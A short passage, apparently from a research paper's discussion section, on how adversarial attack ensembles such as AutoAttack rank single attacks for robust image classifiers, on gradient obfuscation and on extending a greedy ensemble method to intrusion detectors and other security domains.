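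Even with these results, the ranking of single attacks may vary widely between models. Square can be the best attack on one model and the worst on another without harming AutoAttack, because another attack in the ensemble succeeds where Square fails. For robust image classifiers, the choice of attack therefore matters most to testers who rely on only one.

The high scores are also relative to the pool, which contains only gradient-based white-box attacks. If a defence obscured its gradients, the AOI would not show this, though Square or a search like that of Yao and colleagues might still break the defence.

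None of these studies tested an ensemble on network traffic, phishing pages or malware, where Sheatsley and colleagues found that rankings of single attacks often changed. An ensemble built on photographs may leave out an attack that is effective in those domains. But the greedy method doesn't depend on images. A tester could apply it to the 576 attacks and a set of intrusion detectors, provided the attacks obeyed the rules of the domain. The tester could then check the ensemble on detectors held out from the search.
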